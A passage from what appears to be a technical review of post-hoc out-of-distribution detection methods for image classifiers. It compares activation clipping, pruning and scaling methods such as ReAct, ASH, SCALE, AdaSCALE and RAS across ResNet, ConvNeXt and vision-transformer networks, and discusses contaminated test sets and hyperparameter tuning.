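| ASH-S | 15.05 | 96.61 | 41.40 | 90.02 |
| SCALE | 12.57 | 97.27 | 38.99 | 90.74 |

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Places was again an exception to the average results. SCALE lowered AUROC on Places from 77.72% to 72.66%, and ASH-S lowered it to 71.62%.

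The large gains in the table do not carry over to every CIFAR network and set of test images. Kim and colleagues used the OpenOOD version of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and measured an average AUROC of 89.64% for energy, 86.21% for SCALE and 85.23% for ASH-S.

Xu and colleagues chose the 85th percentile for ImageNet using OpenOOD's validation set, which contains real OOD images. This gives SCALE an advantage over methods such as ReAct, which was tuned only on noise. AUROC rose up to that percentile and fell beyond it, probably because r depends too much on a few values when fewer than 15% of the 2,048 units are in the denominator.

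They also state that SCALE cannot change the predicted class, because it multiplies all activations equally. That is strictly true only when the final layer has no biases, because the biases are not multiplied. Suppose class A gets 1.0 from the activations and 0.2 from its bias, while class B gets 1.1 from the activations and has no bias. Class A wins 1.2 to 1.1, but after the activations are multiplied by 4, it loses 4.2 to 4.4. Such cases must be rare on ImageNet, where the reported accuracy does not change.

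Xu and colleagues also used this factor in training. They fine-tuned the ResNet-50 for ten epochs with a method called ISH, which multiplies each example's activations by exp(r) only when computing the gradient for the final layer. This gives more weight to examples with evenly spread activations. With SCALE as the detector, near-OOD AUROC rose from 81.36% to 84.01%. Ten extra epochs of ordinary training raised it to 82.67%, so about half of the improvement comes from the additional training.

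### AdaSCALE: a different percentile for each input

SCALE uses one percentile for all inputs. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) raises the percentile for inputs that seem familiar and lowers it for those that do not. A higher percentile leaves fewer activations in the denominator of the scaling factor r, which makes r larger.

AdaSCALE estimates how familiar an input is by changing the 5% of pixel values that have the least influence on the prediction and running the network again. The largest activations shift more on OOD inputs than on ID ones. The method adds up the shifts of the top 1% of activations, multiplies the sum by 10 and adds the sum of the top 5% of activations from the second run. The second term tends to be higher for ID inputs, the opposite of the first, and Regmi includes it to keep the estimate from becoming too extreme. Without it, average near-OOD AUROC over eight networks fell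 from 80.50% to 78.07%.

AdaSCALE then compares the result with those of some ID images. If F is the share of these images with a result no higher than the input's, the percentile is

p = p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min)

With limits of 60 and 85, an input with F = 0.1 gets a percentile of 82.5, and one with F = 0.9 gets 62.5. If each input's activations were all equal, r would be 5.7 for the first and 2.7 for the second. Ten ID images are enough for the comparison to work well.

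Regmi reports gains over SCALE of 12.96% in near-OOD FPR95 and 6.44% in AUROC, relative to SCALE's own figures. The gains in percentage points, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, are as follows.

| Method | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 67.76 | 74.20 | 21.44 | 95.39 |
| AdaSCALE | 58.98 | 78.98 | 17.84 | 96.14 |

Averaged over two networks, AdaSCALE's near-OOD AUROC was 1.1 points higher than SCALE's on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points higher on CIFAR-100. Regmi also found that SCALE was within 0.2 points of the plain energy score on CIFAR-10, while ASH scored far below both. The extra pass through the network makes AdaSCALE take 2.9 times as long as SCALE. Picking the pixels at random works about as well and reduces this to 1.6 times.

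Kim and colleagues could not confirm AdaSCALE's advantage over SCALE on ImageNet. In their tests with a ResNet-50, SCALE had an average AUROC of 90.24%, and the two versions of AdaSCALE had 88.85% and 89.81%. The test images may explain the disagreement, because Regmi's near-OOD average includes ImageNet-O, a set of deceptive images that Kim and colleagues left out. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) measured AUROCs of 28.6% for MSP and 59.9% for SCALE on that set with a ResNet-50. A gain of 14 points on ImageNet-O alone would account for AdaSCALE's entire near-OOD lead over SCALE. Different percentile limits may also have contributed.

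### Other scaling methods of 2026

Kim and colleagues make two changes to SCALE. They compute r from absolute values, which makes no difference after ReLU, and they subtract a penalty λA. A is the negative share of the contributions to the top logit, measured by absolute size. If the positive contributions add up to 6 and the negative ones to −2, A is 2/8, or 0.25. OOD inputs tend to have a higher A, so this method uses the negative contributions as evidence, while DICE removes most of them.

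The penalty raised SCALE's average AUROC from 90.24% to 90.65% on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and from 86.21% to 91.62% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where SCALE with the penalty scored two points higher than plain energy. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than several simpler scores.

Two other methods use information from before the penultimate layer. In a ResNet, each penultimate activation is the average of a channel's values over a grid of image positions, so it does not show whether the channel responded weakly everywhere or strongly in one place. *DAVIS* adds a multiple of each channel's standard deviation to its average before applying SCALE. On five far-OOD sets for ImageNet, this lowered a ResNet-50's FPR95 from 24.76% to 22.80%.

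*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the activations unchanged and multiplies the score by a factor. To compute the factor, it takes one statistic for each channel (the mean, standard deviation or maximum), clips each value at a ceiling and sums the results. The ceiling is chosen using ID images with added noise. In the earlier example, clipping the means at 2 gives factors of 8 for (3, 3, 2, 2) and 5 for (7, 1, 1, 1). This factor is also larger when activation is even across channels, but unlike r it grows with overall strength up to the ceiling.

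The next table gives average FPR95 for a ResNet-50 on the four ImageNet sets and for each CIFAR ResNet-18 on six sets. The last two rows use the energy score after ReAct.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 30.77 | 29.76 | 57.76 |
| SCALE | 21.89 | 21.05 | 48.10 |
| Catalyst with means, ReAct | 17.02 | 19.88 | 41.93 |
| Catalyst with maxima, ReAct | 17.64 | 13.19 | 34.66 |

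Hassan and colleagues attribute Catalyst's success to the information that averaging discards. That fits the CIFAR results, where the maxima clearly beat the means. On ImageNet, however, the means do slightly better, and they are the penultimate activations themselves, so the gain over SCALE there must come from how Catalyst combines clipping with scaling. On the harder task of separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, Catalyst improves on SCALE only marginally.

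## Tests on different network architectures

Most of the results so far come from ResNets, DenseNets and similar networks, whose penultimate-layer activations are never negative. Guglielmo and Masana tested clipping, pruning and scaling on more architectures, using the OpenOOD test sets. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. For ImageNet-1K they used a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet-B0, two sizes of ConvNeXt (a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers) and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They tuned each method's settings on separate OOD data and computed the energy score. The table gives average AUROCs.

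| ID data and network | Energy | ReAct | DICE | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00 | 89.31 | 82.27 | 82.90 | 85.18 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15 | 80.52 | 79.80 | 81.52 | 81.29 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51 | 88.13 | 87.19 | 90.51 | 90.29 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03 | 87.15 | 83.80 | 89.68 | 90.42 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76 | 84.27 | 43.32 | 56.18 | 59.05 |
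| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.36 | 77.87 | 57.78 | 32.59 | 60.10 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.36 | 80.85 | 58.10 | 26.86 | 65.22 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.35 | 79.12 | 75.53 | 22.68 | 68.64 |

SCALE does best on the ResNet-50, but ReAct is more dependable. It improves on energy everywhere except CIFAR-10, and by 21 points on ConvNeXt-B. ASH-S nearly matches SCALE on the ResNet-50, but it scores so far below 50% on the last three networks that reversing its ranking would give a fairly good detector.

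ReAct improves on the energy score most where energy alone performs badly, and in those cases a simpler score may work just as well. On ViT-B/16, plain MSP reached 81.03%, almost two points more than ReAct. MSP ignores the overall level of the logits, which can be misleading in some networks.

### Why scaling and pruning fail without ReLU

Guglielmo and Masana list ten highly accurate ImageNet classifiers, only two of which have penultimate activations that cannot be negative. The others use functions such as GELU and SiLU, which can output some negative values.

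ASH-S and SCALE scale by a factor of exp(r). After ReLU, the ratio r is at least 1 and measures how evenly the activation is spread. Without ReLU, activations can be negative, and r no longer measures this. For example, the activations (2, 1, −1, −2) add up to 0 and the top two add up to 3, so r is 0 and the factor is 1. If the last activation is −3 instead, r is −1/3 and the factor is 0.72.

This can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose the predicted class has weights (1, 1, −1, −1), and each method counts the top two activations. The table gives the class's logit for an ID input and an OOD input.

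| Method | ID (2, 1, −1, −2) | OOD (3, 1, 0, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4.5 |
| Clipping at 2 | 6 | 3.5 |
| ASH-P | 3 | 4 |
| SCALE | 6 | 10.8 |
| ASH-S | 3 | 9.6 |

The ID input's negative activations support the class because each one is multiplied by a negative weight, which raises the logit. ASH removes these activations, and SCALE gives the input a smaller factor because of them.

Guglielmo and Masana's results suggest that pruning contributes more to the failures than the ratio does, although they blame the ratio. ASH-P, which prunes without scaling, had an AUROC of 22.32% on ViT-B/16 and 16.89% on ConvNeXt-B. SCALE, which uses the ratio without pruning, had an AUROC less than four points below that of energy on ViT-B/16 and almost six points above it on ConvNeXt-B.

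Scaling can also work on these networks. In the same paper's tests, one version of AdaSCALE, which varies SCALE's percentile between inputs, reached 82.43% on ViT-B/16 and 85.79% on ConvNeXt-B. Kim and colleagues use another remedy: they compute r from absolute values, so it can never fall below 1. For (2, 1, −1, −2), r is then 6/4, or 1.5.

The losses on EfficientNet are harder to explain, because its SiLU activation never outputs a value below about −0.28, yet SCALE lost almost 18 points and DICE lost 33. DICE ranks weights by their average contribution. Without ReLU, a unit that is strongly positive for some classes and strongly negative for others can average close to zero, so DICE would remove weights that matter. This may explain DICE's losses on ConvNeXt, but it is less convincing for EfficientNet, and on ViT-B/16 DICE improved on energy by three points.

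ReAct leaves negative activations unchanged, so it keeps the evidence that ASH deletes, but it also keeps negative spikes. An activation of −10 with a weight of −1 adds 10 to a logit, the same as an activation of 10 with a weight of 1.

### Do the methods' assumptions hold?

SCALE's theorem assumes that the mean of the activations, relative to their spread, is higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. Guglielmo and Masana tested this assumption on the first four setups in the table above, all of which use ReLU, and found that it failed in three. In those three, the largest activations made up a greater share of the total on ID inputs than on OOD inputs at most of the percentiles, the opposite of what SCALE requires.

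But SCALE beat the energy score in three of the four setups, so it must have helped in at least two where the condition failed. The difference may have been small or favourable at the percentile chosen by tuning. The condition also leaves out the final layer's weights.

The paper's plots of sorted activations help explain why ReAct fails on CIFAR-10. ReAct relies on the largest activations being higher on average for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, as they are on the ImageNet ResNet-50. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, they are lower for OOD inputs, so clipping tends to reduce ID activations more. The other two ResNet-18 networks show a similar pattern, so Guglielmo and Masana suggest that the pattern depends more on the model than on the dataset.

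### Ranked Activation Shift

Guglielmo and Masana designed Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) to avoid assumptions about the sign or distribution of activations. RAS sorts the activations of each ID training image by size and averages the sorted lists to get a profile. For a new input, it gives the unit with the largest activation the largest value in the profile, the unit with the second-largest activation the second-largest value, and so on.

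With a profile of (4, 2, 1, −1), the activations (0.5, 7, −3, 1) become (1, 4, −1, 2). An activation of 70 instead of 7 would give the same result.

After this step, every input has the same set of values and therefore the same feature norm, so only the order of the units can affect the score. Like MaxCosine, RAS discards the norm, but it also discards the sizes of the gaps between activations.

The next table compares RAS with the best result among energy, ReAct, DICE, SCALE and the three versions of ASH. FPR95 follows OpenOOD's convention of treating OOD inputs as the positive class.

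| ID data and network | AUROC, RAS | AUROC, best other | FPR95, RAS | FPR95, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.24 | 90.00 (energy) | 40.16 | 48.24 (energy) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 82.09 | 81.52 (ASH-S) | 52.31 | 54.29 (ASH-S) |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 89.51 | 90.51 (ASH-S) | 36.70 | 38.15 (ASH-S) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 86.55 | 90.42 (SCALE) | 40.92 | 34.02 (SCALE) |
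| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 83.78 | 84.27 (ReAct) | 46.87 | 49.01 (ReAct) |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 83.31 | 77.87 (ReAct) | 46.28 | 69.45 (ReAct) |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 84.86 | 80.85 (ReAct) | 45.29 | 64.06 (ReAct) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 81.48 | 79.12 (ReAct) | 55.19 | 65.23 (DICE) |

The paper's claim that RAS beats the other methods in every setup except the ResNet-50 holds only for FPR95. RAS has the highest AUROC in five of the eight setups. These comparisons leave out AdaSCALE, which Guglielmo and Masana compare separately. AdaSCALE has a higher AUROC than RAS in seven setups but a worse (higher) FPR95 in six.

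RAS also has a smaller advantage over scores that don't use energy. On ViT-B/16, it beats MSP by less than half a point in AUROC. A relative version of the Mahalanobis score, which compares an input's distance to the nearest class average with its distance to the data as a whole, reaches 87.60% on the same network.

To find out where the gains come from, Guglielmo and Masana tested two partial versions. One only lowers activations above the profile, and the other only raises those below it. The table gives the change in AUROC relative to energy.

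| ID data | Lowering only | Raising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.53 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.16 | +0.88 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.01 | +1.86 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | +2.01 | +2.17 | +2.86 |

On the ResNet-50, raising low activations helps about as much as lowering high ones, so spikes are only part of the problem. On CIFAR-10, lowering high activations alone works better than full RAS, which loses three points on house numbers and two on handwritten digits.

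RAS hardly affects classification accuracy, which fell from 76.17% to 76.04% on the ResNet-50. A few ID images are enough to build a useful profile, and separate profiles for each class brought no gain. But the benefit depends on the score, and RAS lowered the AUROC of MSP from 81.55% to 80.82% on the ResNet-50.

### Other comparisons across architectures

*CADRef*, by Ling, Chang and colleagues, tested seven ImageNet networks on six OOD sets. The score in the last column of the table is the sum of the absolute activations, which is another measure of the feature norm. All figures are AUROCs.

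| Network | MSP | Energy | ReAct | DICE | ASH-S | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.14 | 79.85 | 86.03 | 82.48 | 90.11 | 79.69 |
| RegNet | 78.34 | 81.55 | 86.62 | 77.92 | 89.37 | 65.36 |
| DenseNet-201 | 77.76 | 81.09 | 78.46 | 79.20 | 87.56 | 68.66 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.33 | 71.04 | 79.65 | 71.65 | 18.06 | 20.11 |
| Swin-B | 77.81 | 63.18 | 81.91 | 45.79 | 19.18 | 15.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.23 | 52.91 | 78.15 | 45.12 | 20.30 | 14.09 |
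| MaxViT-T | 80.36 | 73.01 | 63.78 | 63.20 | 55.26 | 22.12 |

These results confirm both the collapse of ASH-S and ReAct's large gains over energy on ViT and ConvNeXt. But ReAct lowered AUROC on the DenseNet and on MaxViT, another transformer, where the drop was nine points.

Another possible reason for ASH-S's collapse is that its score mostly reflects the size of the activations that remain after pruning. The norm column shows that OOD inputs usually have larger norms than ID inputs on the last four networks, and on three of them ASH-S performs about as badly as the norm. MaxNorm, the norm part of Decoupling MaxLogit, would probably also rank most inputs the wrong way round on these networks.

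Ling and colleagues propose scoring an input by its distance from the average activations of its predicted class, divided by its norm. When the distance is measured with absolute differences, this score has an average AUROC of 87.74% over the seven networks, compared with 79.23% for ReAct.

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) found smaller gains from ReAct on transformers. ReAct raised the energy score's average AUROC from 79.3% to 81.8% on ViT-B/16 and from 84.0% to 86.7% on Swin-B. ASH's average AUROC was only 36.8% on ViT-B/16 and 53.4% on Swin-B. SCALE lost eight points on ViT-B/16 but gained one on Swin-B, so scaling does not fail on every transformer.

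CORE splits an input's activation vector into a part that points along the weights of the predicted class and a remainder at right angles to it. The remainder does not affect that class's logit, but ID inputs of the same class tend to have similar remainders. CORE measures the cosine between the input's remainder and the class's average remainder, rescales it and adds it to the rescaled energy score. In the paper that introduced it, CORE reached 84.3% on ViT-B/16 and 90.7% on Swin-B.

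*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports the largest comparison, which tested 26 ImageNet networks on NINCO, a collection of images from 64 unfamiliar classes. Adding ReAct to the energy score raised its AUROC on 20 of the 26 networks, but the combination beat plain MSP on only six. This supports the view that clipping often corrects a weakness of the energy score that MSP does not have.

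On one of the exceptions, a ResNet-50, ReAct lowered AUROC from 81.2% to 64.6%. On Guglielmo and Masana's ResNet-50, it raised AUROC on NINCO from 79.7% to 81.7%. Architecture alone therefore does not determine whether clipping will help, because versions trained differently can respond differently.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD gains

Averages over all test sets don't show how much of the improvement comes from easy cases, so the next table lists Guglielmo and Masana's ImageNet AUROCs separately for near-OOD and far-OOD sets. It includes the transformer Swin-T from their supplement. The near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which consists of ImageNet-21K classes that resemble the ID classes.

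| Network | Near, energy | Near, ReAct | Near, RAS | Far, energy | Far, ReAct | Far, RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 89.5 | 93.7 | 93.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 79.0 | 91.1 | 89.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.9 | 71.8 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 89.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 65.2 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 55.5 | 83.3 | 90.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 62.4 | 69.3 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 85.7 | 87.7 |
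| Swin-T | 73.2 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 81.3 | 88.2 | 89.1 |

The gains are usually larger on far-OOD inputs than on near-OOD inputs. On EfficientNet-B0, for example, ReAct gains 12 points on far-OOD inputs and less than one on near-OOD inputs. ViT-B/16 is an exception, with gains of about seven points on both. MSP still does better than ReAct and RAS on the near-OOD sets for ViT-B/16, with 73.5%.

The energy score has an unusual fault on ConvNeXt-B, where it does worse on far-OOD inputs than on near-OOD ones. ReAct's 28-point gain there is better evidence of that fault than of how well clipping would work on a network where the energy score works properly.

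Yang and colleagues found a smaller difference between ReAct's near-OOD and far-OOD gains on transformers than on a ResNet-50. On Swin-B, ReAct improved the average by 2.1 points on near-OOD sets and 2.9 on far-OOD sets. On the ResNet-50, the gains were 1.4 and 5.7 points.

### Familiar objects in the OOD test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common ImageNet test sets and found that many show an ImageNet class and so are not OOD. They left out unclear cases when calculating the percentages below.

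| OOD test set | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the categories themselves. The Places set includes hayfields and cornfields, and ImageNet has classes for hay and corn. Other images happen to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

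Places, Textures and the iNaturalist plants are three of the four out-of-distribution datasets in the main ImageNet tests of ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE. The fourth, SUN, shares many categories with Places. Huang and Li selected the Places images in 2021 from 50 categories that they described as absent from ImageNet, but several overlap with ImageNet classes.

A detector that treated the familiar objects in Places like other ID inputs would accept 95% of the images showing them, so its FPR95 on Places could not fall below about 57%. Sun and colleagues reported 33.85% for ReAct. Even if ReAct rejected every unfamiliar scene, it must have rejected at least 43% of the images that show an ImageNet class. Many of these objects may be small or partly hidden, but missing them still lowers a detector's FPR95.

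When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images containing in-distribution classes from their Places sample, the FPR95 of a vision transformer fell by 19.6 points with MSP and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis score. The contaminated sample had therefore made the difference between the two scores look smaller than it was.

The problem also affects the near-OOD results. On SSB-hard, a detector that separated the OOD images perfectly, but could not tell the contaminating ID images from other ID images, would have an AUROC of only about 79%. NINCO avoids this problem because its makers checked all 5,879 images themselves. In Guglielmo and Masana's results, ReAct's gain was larger on NINCO than on SSB-hard for all six ImageNet networks. With ConvNeXt-B, ReAct gained 15.8 points on NINCO and 8.2 on SSB-hard. With EfficientNet-B0, it gained 4.8 points on NINCO but lost 3.5 on SSB-hard. Contamination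 may therefore hide some of the near-OOD benefit, though the two sets also contain different kinds of images.

NINCO is no longer the only clean option. Liang and colleagues describe ImageNet-OOD, another manually curated set, which has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

### Settings tuned on OOD data

Guglielmo and Masana tuned ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE on a separate OOD dataset, while RAS has no settings to tune. This gives the older methods an advantage in the comparison, because a deployed detector would rarely have examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet to tune on.

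The tuning cannot have found the best possible settings, because ASH-P scored 50 points below the energy score on ViT-B/16 and DICE scored 33 points below it on EfficientNet-B0. ReAct with a very high ceiling, DICE with a sparsity of zero and ASH-P with no pruning are all identical to the energy score, so a search that included such settings, with suitable validation images, would not choose one that does much worse. Either the search covered only stronger settings or performance on the validation images was a poor predictor of performance on the test images. These results are a reason not to use the methods with their usual settings on a new architecture, but they do not prove that no setting would work.

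The ASH results on ConvNeXt-T are also inconsistent. All three versions score between 31% and 33% in the main comparison, while the supplement lists 70.86% for an unspecified version of ASH.

Tuning can also favour the test sets researchers use, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting results for each OOD class as well as the average, because a consistent gain over many classes is better evidence than a large gain on a few. They also suggest simple artificial tests, such as plain black images, which a camera fault could produce. On a ConvNeXt, with or without extra pre-training, plain MSP rejected every black image, while the Mahalanobis score accepted them all even though it detected many natural OOD images.
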